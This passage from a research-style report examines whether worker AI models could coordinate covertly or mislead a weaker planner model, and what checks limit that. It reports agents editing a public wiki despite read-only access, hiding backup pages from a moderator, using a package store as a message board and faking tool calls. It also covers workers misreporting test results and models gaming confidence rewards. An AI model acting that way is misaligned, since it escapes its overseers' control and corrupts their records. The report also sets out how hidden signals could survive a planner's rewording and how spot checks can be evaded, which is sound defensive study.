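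2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

points, so it pays only if p is above one third.

Two workers can coordinate only if both gain from the same outcome and each can predict what the other will do. That prediction could come from a message or from a convention both already follow. The expected gain must also be large enough for them to act on the prediction. A message is a hidden signal if the planner can read it but doesn't recognize it as a signal.

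### Getting a signal past the planner

When workers see only the planner's briefs, a signal from one worker to another would have to survive the planner restating the first worker's report in its own words. A signal that depended on exact wording would probably be lost. The substance of a report, such as a suggestion to look at the storage system next, is more likely to get through, but the planner can see and evaluate it.

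Shared files remove this obstacle. One helper's exact words could reach another through the Fermat team's shared database without passing through the lead. A worker's exact words can also reach another worker when the planner pastes the full report into the next brief.

A hidden signal can be just a few bits long, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Choosing among n plans takes log₂ n bits, so three bits are enough to choose one of eight. Ten bits could specify which of ten modules to rewrite, with one bit for each module. Even if the planner's rewording garbled each bit independently 10% of the time, a three-bit signal would arrive intact 73% of the time. A 420-token report has room for far more than three bits, so a developer can't rule out signals just by keeping reports short.

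Language models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, but according to *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), researchers have typically specified the code in advance or trained the models to use one.

### Agreeing on what a signal means

Even a perfect channel is useless if the sender and receiver have no shared code. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a two-player game. The first player sees either a cat or a dog. It can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to show the animal to the second player, who then guesses which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Either player can also end the game early for a small reward. Showing the animal guarantees a net gain of 5 points, so using the light is better on average only if the second player interprets it correctly more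 than 75% of the time.

The players had no chance to agree on what the light meant. Gemini 3 Pro used it to mean a cat, GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each treated its own reading as the natural one. Some models switched on the light regardless of which animal they saw, so it carried no information. The models did worse when told they were playing with a copy of themselves. GPT-5.2 went from paying to show the animal about 75% of the time to doing so about 5% of the time, and it switched on the light in all other cases.

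Newer models are much better at this kind of problem. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had models write game strategies as programs, which the models could test only against themselves. In one version of the cooperative card game Yokai, GPT-6 Astra's strategies scored 7.5 with themselves and 7.3 with strategies from separate runs. A standard learning method also scored 7.5 with itself but only 1.6 with strategies from separate runs. So current models can often find a way of playing that an unfamiliar partner will understand. But the researchers had asked the models to do this, and gave both players the same score. A worker that understood another's signal would have no reason to follow it unless both wanted the same outcome.

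### Matching without messages

Workers may not need to send each other anything to coordinate. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that people can often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out, which he called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match. They would win 1% of the time if they chose at random, but people often settle on 1, 50 or 100.

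In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 language models to answer 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a color. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others had to match an unseen partner's answer or avoid matching it. The table shows how often two answers matched.

| Pair | Any valid answer | Told to match | Told to differ |
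|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Much of the agreement between copies came from their similarity, since they matched 58% of the time even when they had no reason to. But the models also adjusted their choices when they had to match. They chose the number 1 in 78.8% of answers then, compared with 5.8% when any positive number would do. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised agreement by less than two percentage points.

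Matching rates this high would exceed the one-third threshold in the storage example, but only if blaming the storage system seemed the obvious choice to both workers. A scheme that required workers to take different roles would be harder, because copies often gave the same answer even when they were trying to differ. More reasoning may not help, since Aharon and colleagues found that it did not improve coordination in the two models whose reasoning effort they varied.

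Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, tested whether copies of a model would use focal points to break a rule. Up to 128 copies took the same four-question quiz, and each copy's private notes held the answers to only two of the questions. The copies could all edit a wiki with no search function or list of pages, so a copy could find another's answer only by guessing the exact title of the page it was on. The instructions forbade sharing answers and did not mention that the other players were copies.

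The researchers measured how often copies got a missing answer right after reading it on another copy's page. Averaged over five models, this happened 17% of the time with two copies, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. More copies help because a reader needs only one match. If h copies know the answer, and each has an independent chance π of having posted it under the title that the reader tries, the chance of finding it is

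1 − (1 − π)^h.

With π = 10%, the chance is 10% for one copy and 57% for eight. A fuller version of this calculation, using only data from pairs, predicted results for groups of up to 16 copies to within about two percentage points. Larger groups mostly shared more than it predicted, partly because some copies imitated what they saw. When the researchers showed pairs of Gemma 3 27B a page from a 64-copy game, the proportion of copies that posted an answer they held rose from 20% to 63%.

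Mixing models made sharing harder. Two copies of Qwen3-8B chose the same title 30% of the time and two copies of Gemma did so 64% of the time, but a Qwen3-8B paired with a Gemma matched only about 5% of the time. The models also responded very differently to the rule. In groups of 16, Gemma copies still obtained 73% of their missing answers this way with the rule in place. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so under the rule, but did 55% of the time without it. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 almost never did so in either case.

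Tan and colleagues told every copy about the wiki and gave it a reason to look there, which is much of what coordination needs. A planner's workers might not know of a shared location or have a reason to check it, though workers with shared files would at least have somewhere to leave signals for each other.

### Conventions that form through experience

Copies can also develop a convention that none of them started with. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 copies of a model at random and had each choose one of ten letters. Both copies gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't, and each could see the choices from its last five games. In three of the four models tested, the whole group was using a single letter by the fifteenth round.

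When the groups had only two letters to choose from, they tended to settle on a particular one, even though single copies showed no clear preference at the start. A developer who tested one worker at a time could therefore miss a bias that appears only after workers interact. A few stubborn copies could sometimes overturn an established convention, but the share required ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

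The letters had no meaning, and the copies learned their partner's choice after every game. Workers that report once to a planner and then stop get no such feedback.

### Tacit collusion between pricing programs

Economists have studied a closer parallel, in which programs coordinate at a customer's expense. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two simple learning programs set prices for competing products in a simulated market. The programs exchanged no messages, but each could see the other's last price. Each kept a table of values Q(s, a), estimating the present and future profit from charging price a when the last prices were s. After earning a profit π and seeing the new prices s′, it updated the entry:

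Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here α sets how fast the program learns, δ sets how much weight it gives future profit, and the maximum is over the prices a′ it could charge next. On a scale where 0% is the profit under ordinary competition and 100% is what a monopolist would earn, the programs' profits reached 70–90%. The programs had learned to punish price cuts. If one lowered its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

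The result depended on how much the algorithms valued future profits. Calvano and colleagues normally set the discount factor δ to 0.95. When they reduced it to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and up to about 12 percentage points of that could reflect the limited set of available prices. The gain rose slightly at even lower values of δ, which they attribute to a side effect on learning, but it stayed small. This supports the idea that myopic workers would be less likely to collude.

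The programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle at typical settings, but language models can reach high prices quickly. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told models to maximize long-term profit without suggesting that they collude. Pairs of models soon charged well above the competitive price, and small changes in the instructions affected the size of the gap. The researchers also replaced a model's recent reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. Its prices then rose, which suggests that such reasoning was partly responsible for the high prices.

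Evidence from real markets is less direct. Fish and colleagues cite Adams and colleagues, who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Collusion could explain this, but so could each firm independently getting better at setting prices.

Sellers who collude on prices have advantages that worker models usually lack. They see each other's prices, compete repeatedly and profit directly when prices stay high. A worker that never sees another worker's report can't punish that worker for telling the planner the truth.

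### Traits passed on through training data

Workers could also come to favor the same outcome because one model's output helped train another. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that models can pick up traits from apparently unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes acquired the teacher's obsession, even though the data contained no references to cats.

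Skills can transfer in a similar way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered general instructions, and a student that started from the same model became better at counting letters after training on those answers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) concludes that the effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, though there is decent evidence of transfer between different models. Some of that transfer may come from subtle traces of the transferred preference in the data, which people and models could often find.

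Researchers disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns to imitate the internal change that an instruction produced in the teacher. In its experiments, the traits that failed to pass to the student, such as a liking for raccoons, were also ones the researchers could not produce by making that internal change directly. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* instead attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of parameters added to the model.

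On all of these accounts, the student has to train on the teacher's output, so a worker that only reads another worker's report would not acquire that worker's traits this way. But if a developer trained new workers on old workers' reports, a preference for rewrites might carry over even after the developer had deleted every mention of rewriting from the reports.

### Agents that found a shared place to write

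Agents have also coordinated outside experiments designed to study coordination. Tan and colleagues describe about 17,000 edits that OpenAI agents made to a German public wiki in May and June 2026, although the agents should have had read-only access to the internet. According to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), the agents' tasks seem to have had a time limit, so they left each other answers. When they noticed a moderator deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies whose titles began with "ZZZ". The agents that attacked Hugging Face also used an internal store of software packages as a message board.

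These cases show that agents will leave messages in a shared place without their developer's permission. They aren't evidence of a secret code, since people could read the wiki messages once they found them. How the agents chose the same wiki is still unknown. Both cases apparently arose in OpenAI's own training or testing, and the agents were sharing information to complete their tasks, not to mislead a planner.

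### When workers would have a reason to coordinate

A myopic worker gains nothing from the outcome of another worker's subtask, so it has no reason to send a signal or follow one. That changes if the developer rewards all the workers for the team's final result. If the graders also favored rewrites, every worker would gain whenever any module was rewritten, even one it had never seen.

Training could also give every copy the same disposition, so that they behave as if they had a common aim. Workers that share a bias already push the plan in the same direction, so they often don't need signals. Signals would matter more if the workers had to settle on one of many equally attractive plans, or if some had to report a problem while others stayed silent.

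A researcher could distinguish hidden signals from a shared disposition by giving the same workers the same modules twice, once with shared files and once without. Any bias toward rewriting that remained without the files could not have come from messages in them. A shared disposition is the more likely explanation for suspicious agreement among short-lived workers that report only to the planner. Hidden signals become more plausible when workers run for a long time, share files and receive a common reward.

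## Whether a weak planner limits what the system achieves

A weak planner could limit what the system achieves even when all the workers are honest, or it could let a biased worker gain control. One problem doesn't imply the other. In the rewrite-or-repair case, a planner that always follows its worker doesn't limit performance if the worker is honest, but it does very badly if the worker always recommends rewriting.

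Researchers who compare weak and strong planners usually give them honest workers and count completed tasks. Their results are therefore evidence about how well the system performs, but not about whether dishonest workers could steer the planner.

### When the plan is the bottleneck

Suppose a project succeeds only if the planner makes the right plan and the workers complete all five of its subtasks. If the plan is right 70% of the time and each subtask independently succeeds 98% of the time, the project's chance of success is

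0.7 × 0.98⁵ ≈ 63%.

Perfect workers would raise this only to 70%, while a planner that was right 90% of the time would raise it to 81%.

The planner matters less when the subtasks are hard. If workers complete each subtask only 80% of the time, the project succeeds 23% of the time. A perfect planner would raise that to 33%, but workers that completed each subtask 98% of the time would raise it to 63%.

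Workers can sometimes fix a bad plan, although the calculation assumes they can't. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) describes a software bug that a pair of models fixed only because the worker added a parameter missing from the plan.

### Replacing the planner or the workers

Liu had pairs of models fix reported bugs in open-source Python programs. The planner couldn't open the code, so it sent the worker to investigate, wrote a plan from the worker's reports, and reviewed the result. The worker was always GPT-5-mini, a small model. On the same 50 bugs, the pair fixed 32 when the planner was the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 21 when it was another GPT-5-mini. The small planner wrote plausible plans that named nonexistent files or missed the cause of the bug, and the worker carried them out.

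GPT-5-mini working alone fixed 22 of the 50 bugs. Liu concludes from a difference of one bug that adding a planner does harm when the planner is no more capable than the worker, but also notes that identical setups can differ by ten percentage points on small samples. The difference of 11 bugs between the two planners is more convincing. On a larger set of 200 bugs, Sonnet directing GPT-5-mini fixed 62%, compared with 60% for Sonnet alone and 51% for GPT-5-mini alone.

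Liu did not test a weak planner with a strong worker, so the experiment can't show whether a better worker would have caught the small planner's mistakes. Some freedom to depart from the plan helped even the weak worker. With Sonnet as planner, the pair fixed 26 of 50 bugs when the worker had to follow the plan exactly. It fixed 32 when the worker could use its own judgment on the first attempt but had to follow exact corrections after that, and 27 when the worker had full freedom on every attempt.

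Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested weak planners with strong workers. The teams answered questions that required combining information from several websites. The table shows the share each team got right.

| Strong / weak model | Both roles strong | Strong planner, weak workers | Weak planner, strong workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 / GPT-5 nano | 34% | 19% | 21% |
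| Claude Sonnet 4.5 / Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 43% (or 32%) | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro / Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 18% | 23% |

In all three families, strong workers with a weak planner did better than weak workers with a strong planner. But the differences were only two to five questions on a 100-question benchmark, so each could easily be due to chance.

The paper also reports that one weak-planner team, Claude Sonnet 3.7 directing Sonnet 4.5, beat an all-Sonnet 4.5 team by 42% to 32%. However, another comparison in the paper implies that the all-Sonnet 4.5 team scored 43%, which would put the weak-planner team one point behind. Kim and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so this is poor evidence that a weak planner can improve a team.

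A clearer result is that using a weak model in either role lowered the GPT and Gemini teams' scores by 13 to 19 points. Across seven mixed teams, the average loss was 12.6 points. Weakness may not explain all of this, because the lowest score, 17%, came from two strong models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro directing GPT-5. They may have worked badly together.

In teams without a planner, where three models debated and then voted, mixing models did not lower scores on average. One GPT-5 with two copies of GPT-5 nano scored 51%, compared with 50% for three copies of GPT-5. A weak model therefore seems to hurt performance more when the rest of the team depends on it for a particular role.

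### Work that should not be divided

A planner can also hold back workers that are just as capable as it is, by dividing a task that one agent could do more easily. Kim and colleagues tested this with the same model in every role. In a game where agents craft objects from a list of materials, single agents succeeded 57% of the time on average and teams with a planner only 28%. To make a stone wall, for example, a planner sent one worker to look up the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to craft the wall. Only the third job was necessary, since the recipe was quick to find and everyone could see the materials.

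On financial analysis, the planner raised the average score from 35% to 63%. Workers could study a company's legal filings, news coverage and operations separately, and the planner could then combine what they found.

In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, how well a single agent did on a task best predicted whether a team would help. Once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, adding more agents is unlikely to improve the result. Kim and colleagues present this as a practical rule, not a universal law. If it holds, then as workers improve, the best plan will more often be to give the whole task to one of them, which takes very little planning skill.

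### Reasoning and size

Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, conclude that systems like these are "planner-limited rather than executor-limited". They varied the sizes of the planner and workers separately, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. The planner had three workers, which searched the web, ran code and read files. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter planner's results on 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants, with and without written reasoning before acting.

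| Planner | 1.7-billion workers | 8-billion workers | 32-billion workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 7.9% | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| With reasoning | 23.0% | 23.0% | 23.6% |

Giving the planner reasoning helped far more than using larger workers. In one case, a planner without reasoning called a video-analysis tool that didn't exist, got nothing back, and kept trying until it had used all 15 of its turns. With reasoning, it detected that the tool was missing and found the answer with a single web search.

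But the results do not show that a planner needs to be large. When every model reasoned and the workers had 8 billion parameters, the 8-billion planner scored 24.8% and the 32-billion planner 21.2%, a difference of six questions. The small planner with 32-billion workers also did about as well as a single 32-billion model that reasoned and used the tools itself, which scored 23.0%.

The workers' jobs were also fairly easy, which may be why their size mattered so little. A 1.7-billion-parameter model can run a search about as well as a larger one if the planner specifies what to look for.

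Reasoning also raised the score on competition mathematics from 20% to 55%. The reasoning planner solved these problems itself and stopped calling its workers, so the gain isn't evidence of better delegation.

Żywot and colleagues tested only one family of models. *The Harness Effect* (2026) reports related results from six models run in a new harness with more elaborate coordination. Of 48 scores, 30 improved, 11 stayed about the same and seven fell. All seven declines were in Flash 3.5, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1, while the leading models improved. Six of the seven were on the kinds of work that required the most coordination. The paper suggests that structure that helps a strong model can hinder a weaker one.

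A planner can also be good at one part of the job and worse at another. *SwarmBench* (2026) used a language model to score ten planners separately on dividing tasks, assigning them and combining the results. GPT-5.4 did best overall, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. Claude was more even across the three skills, while Qwen was better at dividing and assigning work than at combining results. A planner like Qwen might give its workers the right questions and then misuse their answers.

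### Small planners trained to delegate

The strongest evidence that a small planner can direct much larger models comes from *ToolOrchestra*, which trained an 8-billion-parameter planner by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The planner got a reward only when its answer was right, and that reward depended on cost, speed and how well it had followed the user's preferences about which tools to use.

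They tested it on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The table compares it with other planners that had access to the same models. "Basic tools" means the model worked alone with web search and a program for running code. The last column gives the average number of calls to GPT-5 per task across three benchmarks.

| Planner | Score with basic tools only | Score with other models to call | Calls to GPT-5 |
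|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 8-billion model | 4.7% | 30.6% | 6.0 |
| Trained 8-billion model | Not reported | 37.1% | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19.8% | 34.6% | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 21.2% | 2.7 |

The trained planner scored two points higher than GPT-5 did with basic tools, at less than a third of the cost. But most of its ability to answer such questions must have come from its workers. Even before training, access to other models raised the small planner's score from 4.7% to 30.6%, mainly because it relied heavily on GPT-5. In a separate trial on 300 exam questions, it used GPT-5 73% of the time.

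GPT-5 was by far the most capable of these models on its own but the worst planner. It gave most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini, and its score fell from 35.1% to 21.2%. Choosing the right worker is evidently a separate skill from answering the question, so a planner with almost no knowledge of a subject can still do well if it assigns the work to the right model.

A fixed rule that sends every question to GPT-5 needs no planner and would score about 35.1%. The untrained planner scored lower than this. The trained planner scored slightly higher and called GPT-5 far less often, so training made the planner worth having, though more for the saved calls than for the accuracy.

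The researchers also replaced the larger models with others that the planner had never used in training, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemma 3. The planner's score on the exam fell to 22.0%, which was still above the untrained planner's 12.6% and slightly above the 19.8% that Opus scored with basic tools. So the planner had learned something general about delegation, but the quality of its workers largely determined how well the system did.

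There may be a minimum size for this kind of planner. *SciOrch* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter planner that directs 16 commercial models on science questions. In early trials, a 4-billion-parameter version failed to divide the questions in a valid way. *Maestro* uses a planner of that smaller size, which suggests that 4 billion parameters isn't always too few. The minimum probably depends on how much of the planning the small model has to do itself.

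### When a worker writes the plan

*Trinity* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reduces the planner's job much further. Its coordinator has only 0.6 billion parameters, and the system discards any text the coordinator writes. At each turn, the coordinator just picks one of seven larger models and gives it one of three roles. A Thinker analyzes the problem and proposes a plan, a Worker carries out a step, and a Verifier decides whether the answer is good enough. The process stops when a Verifier accepts the answer or the turns run out.

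The system solved 86.2% of recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, compared with 83.8% for GPT-5, the best single model in its pool. The larger models write the plans and judge the results, while the 0.6-billion-parameter coordinator decides only which model to ask and in what role. The result therefore doesn't show that a model this small can plan difficult programming work.

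The coordinator's choices matter. Xu and colleagues removed parts of the system and measured its average score on four benchmarks, with a limit on how much each model could write. The full system scored 70.4%. It scored 68.7% without the Thinker role and 67.0% without any roles. When the coordinator could assign roles but had to use the same large model every time, the score fell to between 61.1% and 66.0%, depending on the model. The coordinator therefore contributed most by choosing the right model for each turn.

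Sakana AI, the company behind Trinity, has since built a successor that does more of the planning. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes planners that learn to design a workflow for each request and then have a pool of expert models carry it out. The system looks like a single model to users, so they may not know which model made the plan.

Even trained planners may get little direct practice at deciding when to stop. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) surveys methods for training teams of models and divides a planner's work into five decisions: when to start a worker, which worker to choose, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. None of the methods it covers explicitly trains the decision to stop. A planner that stops accepts the latest report as good enough, and a wrong report does the most damage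 at that point. Trinity avoids the problem by leaving this judgment to a larger model, which gives that model even more control.

### Why the results disagree

These studies' results differ partly because they set different tasks. In the web-research test, the workers had to find and connect information that was hard to locate, so weak workers lowered performance. In GAIA, the workers mostly ran searches and opened files, so a small worker was good enough if the planner gave it sensible instructions. Liu's planner had to work out the cause of a bug from a secondhand description of the code, and a weak model was bad at this.

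Training a planner to direct other models also makes a difference. Kim and colleagues, Liu, and Żywot and colleagues all used general-purpose models without this training. The trained 8-billion-parameter planner beat the untrained one by 6.5 points with familiar workers and 9.4 points with unfamiliar ones. Poor results from an ordinary small model therefore don't show that a trained planner of the same size will do badly.

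The most important difference between these systems is who does the planning. Liu's planner wrote the plan itself, and results were much worse when that planner was weak. Trinity's coordinator never writes a plan, so its inability to write a good one doesn't limit the system. The untrained planner in *ToolOrchestra* could write plans, but it did well largely by sending the work to GPT-5. In both Trinity and *ToolOrchestra*, the workers had taken over much of the real authority.

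This also limits how far the results extend to systems with biased workers. *ToolOrchestra* rewarded its planner for right answers, and its workers were trying to give them. Such training can teach a planner which models are usually right without teaching it to notice when one is misleading it. In TrustFork, where one worker did have a harmful goal, runs with cheaper planners ended with more harm in every pair compared, which is a reason not to assume that the skill carries over.

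A developer who looks only at performance may even have a reason to give up control. Suppose a worker could complete 65% of the projects in the earlier calculation by itself, compared with 63% when the planner makes its own plans and divides the work. The developer would then choose to have the planner forward every project to that worker, and the worker would make every decision that the developer had meant the planner to make.

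## How a weak planner can protect its plan

A planner that can't judge its workers' findings can still control what they have to send it and how it responds. Some simple measures have only partly worked. Workers told to be honest still left many failures unreported, and none of the interventions in TrustFork reduced final harm in every harness. Other safeguards depend less on the planner's judgment of a report because they set the required evidence in advance or leave the checking to software.

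### Setting the rules before the report arrives

Before the worker reports, the planner in the running example could write down that it will order a rewrite only if no patch under 50 lines passes the module's tests. The worker that listed five defects and didn't mention the patch would then have to say whether it had looked for one. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) similarly advises stating in every brief the success criteria, the form of the answer, and when the worker should stop and report uncertainty.

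This takes almost no effort, but the planner has to choose its criteria while it knows little about the module. If the module's storage format can't support a feature the user needs, a small patch might still pass every existing test, and the planner would wrongly choose repair. The planner could let the worker argue for an exception, but then it would be relying on the worker's argument again.

The planner can also have the harness log every attempt. Then the worker that ran ten trials of its prototype and reported only three passes could not have hidden the failures. A single failure would have shown that the prototype was unreliable. The planner doesn't need to understand the log, because software can count the failures. But the harness has to write the log itself, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked tool calls in their transcripts. A log also can't show what the worker never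 tried, such as looking for a patch.

### Evidence that software can check

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's finished work against criteria fixed in advance. One model writes the criteria from the task alone, without seeing the agent's answer or its account of the work, so the agent can't narrow the goal to "the provided tests pass". Other models propose checks, run them and review the results. Ordinary code turns the results into a verdict. A check that crashes doesn't count as evidence, and the log of the agent's actions isn't enough by itself to prove that the final result is right.

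Sun and colleagues used the system to choose among five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. On 36 of these tasks, some attempts had passed and others had failed. With GPT-5.6-luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, the system chose a passing attempt on 30 of the 36, compared with 24 when the same model scored the attempts by reading their transcripts. However, the researchers counted a success whenever a passing attempt ranked first, even if it tied with failing ones. This favors a system that sorts attempts into a few grades, because it produces more ties.

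Sending the verifier's findings back to an agent while it was still working raised the number of command-line tasks it solved from 63 to 73 out of 87, and security tasks from 37 to 45 out of 50. The work took about ten times as long, and the unaided agent didn't get the same extra computing power.

A planner that accepts "all tests pass" could miss a faulty program. In one case, an agent wrote a fast program for a matrix calculation, and it passed the official tests, which checked the answer for only one random matrix of each size. After testing 4,083 inputs, the verifier found one that produced a wrong answer. The agent had already found a failure in its own testing but kept the faulty method.

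The system chose wrongly on six of the 36 tasks. On two, it approved a failing attempt because its checks relied on files as the agent had left them. On two others, it read a requirement too literally and rejected the only passing attempt. On the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check. Models still write the criteria and choose the checks, and Sun and colleagues warn that less capable models may do this badly.

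*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage such mistakes can do. In its system, a planner reads the user's request and lists each requirement as an exact quotation, with a condition that code can test. Software signs the list so that any later change is detectable, and tests the team's final decision against it. When something in the system was working against the user, signed lists cut the rate of final decisions that broke a requirement from 69.4% to 9.0% with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Code caught 78.7% of the bad decisions, while a language model checking the same decisions caught 59.0%.

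When the researchers supplied a correct list, no bad decisions got through, so the remaining risk came from the planner's own reading of the request. They then added one adversarial line before the planner drew up its list. The table shows how often the final decision broke a requirement and how often an extra check on the list refused a legitimate request.

| Model | No attack | One adversarial line | Legitimate requests refused |
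|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 22.2% |

The additional check stopped every bad decision under this attack, but Chen and colleagues designed it after seeing the attacks, which used fixed templates. If a planner asks a worker to survey the module and then sets its criteria, that worker has a similar chance to steer the planner. It would be safer to set the criteria from the user's request before asking for the survey.

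### A second worker as critic

A planner can have a second worker check the first worker's report for mistakes. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends a reviewer that starts without the earlier conversation and can read files but not change them. This requires another run of a strong model, and a reviewer that is a copy of the first worker may repeat its mistakes. The planner also has to check the reviewer's objections, as the debate experiments suggested.

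The planner's job is easier if the critic has to produce something that software can test. The planner could ask the critic for the smallest patch that passes the tests, instead of asking whether the rewrite is justified. A working patch is evidence against the rewrite even if the planner can't follow the code. If the critic finds no patch, that is weaker evidence for the rewrite, because the critic may not have searched hard enough.

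A critic can also object too much. Chen and colleagues cite work by Yamafuji Lun and colleagues in which a language model acting as judge blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs and used 35 times as many tokens as a software check. For each set of checks, Sun and colleagues have their critic look for a case where every check passes but the result is wrong, and for one where the result is right but a check fails.

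There is little direct evidence on how much critics and supporting evidence add to a team's work when its members hand results to each other. In a single example from *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), a team that passed evidence along and verified its answer kept a condition that another system lost.

### Scoring forecasts

A worker can give the planner a probability instead of a recommendation, such as a 70% chance that a repair will work. A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating the probability it really believes. One such rule, the Brier score, gives a penalty of (q − a)², where q is the stated probability and a is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the worker believes the chance is 0.7 and says so, its expected penalty is

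0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21.

If a worker believes the probability is 0.7 but reports 0.4 to make a rewrite look better, its expected penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.30. The increase is the square of the exaggeration, so small exaggerations add little. Reporting 0.6 adds only 0.01, which even a modest reward for causing rewrites could outweigh.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses proper scoring rules to train language models to state their confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such reward, by Damani and colleagues, that gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. A model with an even chance of being right can expect 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points if it tries its best and states its confidence honestly. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, it would expect 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points, so it would do better to give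 an answer it knew was wrong, state zero confidence, and score zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models can exploit confidence rewards on practical datasets as well.

A forecast about a repair also can't be scored unless the repair is tried. Suppose the planner repairs the module only if the stated chance of success is above 50%, and otherwise rewrites it. A worker that believes the chance is 0.7 and says so has an expected penalty of 0.21. If it says 0.4 instead, the planner rewrites the module and the forecast is never scored. To fix this, the developer could try the repair in a random tenth of the cases where the planner would rewrite, and multiply the penalties in those trials by ten. The expected penalty for saying 0.4 would again be 0.30, but the developer would have to carry out some repairs that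 the planner would not have chosen.

### Spot checks

Checking every report could cost as much as doing the work again, so a planner may check only some of them. Compared with honest reporting, suppose a worker gains G from a false report that goes undetected and loses L from one that a check exposes. If the planner checks each report with probability p, and a check exposes a false report with probability d, a false report is worth on average

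(1 − pd)G − pdL.

Honesty pays when this is zero or less, which means that

pd ≥ G / (G + L).

If G is 1 and L is 9, pd must be at least 0.1. If a check exposes a false report a quarter of the time (d = 0.25), the planner has to check 40% of all reports. If d is below 0.1, even checking every report is not enough. This is a serious problem for a weak planner, because it can order more checks but may not recognize a false report when it checks one.

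The condition describes training better than deployment. In training, G and L are differences in score, so they affect how the model learns to report. A deployed worker usually has no score to lose and its parameters don't change, so catching one false report doesn't make the next one less likely. The planner could threaten a penalty in its brief, but that works only if the worker treats the threat as a reason to be honest. Otherwise, checks on a deployed worker help only by stopping individual false reports or by showing the developer that the worker is unreliable.

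Even in training, spot checks could make the worker favor falsehoods that are harder to detect. Suppose the planner checks 40% of reports, and the worker gains 1 point for an undetected falsehood and loses 9 for an exposed one. A falsehood that a check exposes 25% of the time then gains nothing on average, but one that a check exposes only 5% of the time gains 0.8 points.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested random audits with two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader that proposed deals and a risk manager that approved or rejected them. The trader had to state its intent and its compliance with risk limits in fixed fields that software could check. In one version, the trader gained 2 points from an approval and lost 1 if an audit exposed a violation. Audits covered 30% of proposals, too few to expose the two thirds of false reports needed to remove the incentive to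 lie. Even so, only 0.4% of approved deals broke the limits.

Bańka and Chudziak credit the audits with deterring deception, and they mention more deception when the tempting version had no audits. But with the ordinary payoffs, bad approvals stayed below 1% without any audits. The rate was also only 0.6% when each audit checked a single field, even though those audits exposed nothing. GPT-4.1 may simply have been unlikely to lie in this task.

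The planner also has to decide which reports to check. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models how to set a different checking rate for each kind of report. In the running example, the worker gains only from recommending rewrites, so the planner can focus its checks on those recommendations.

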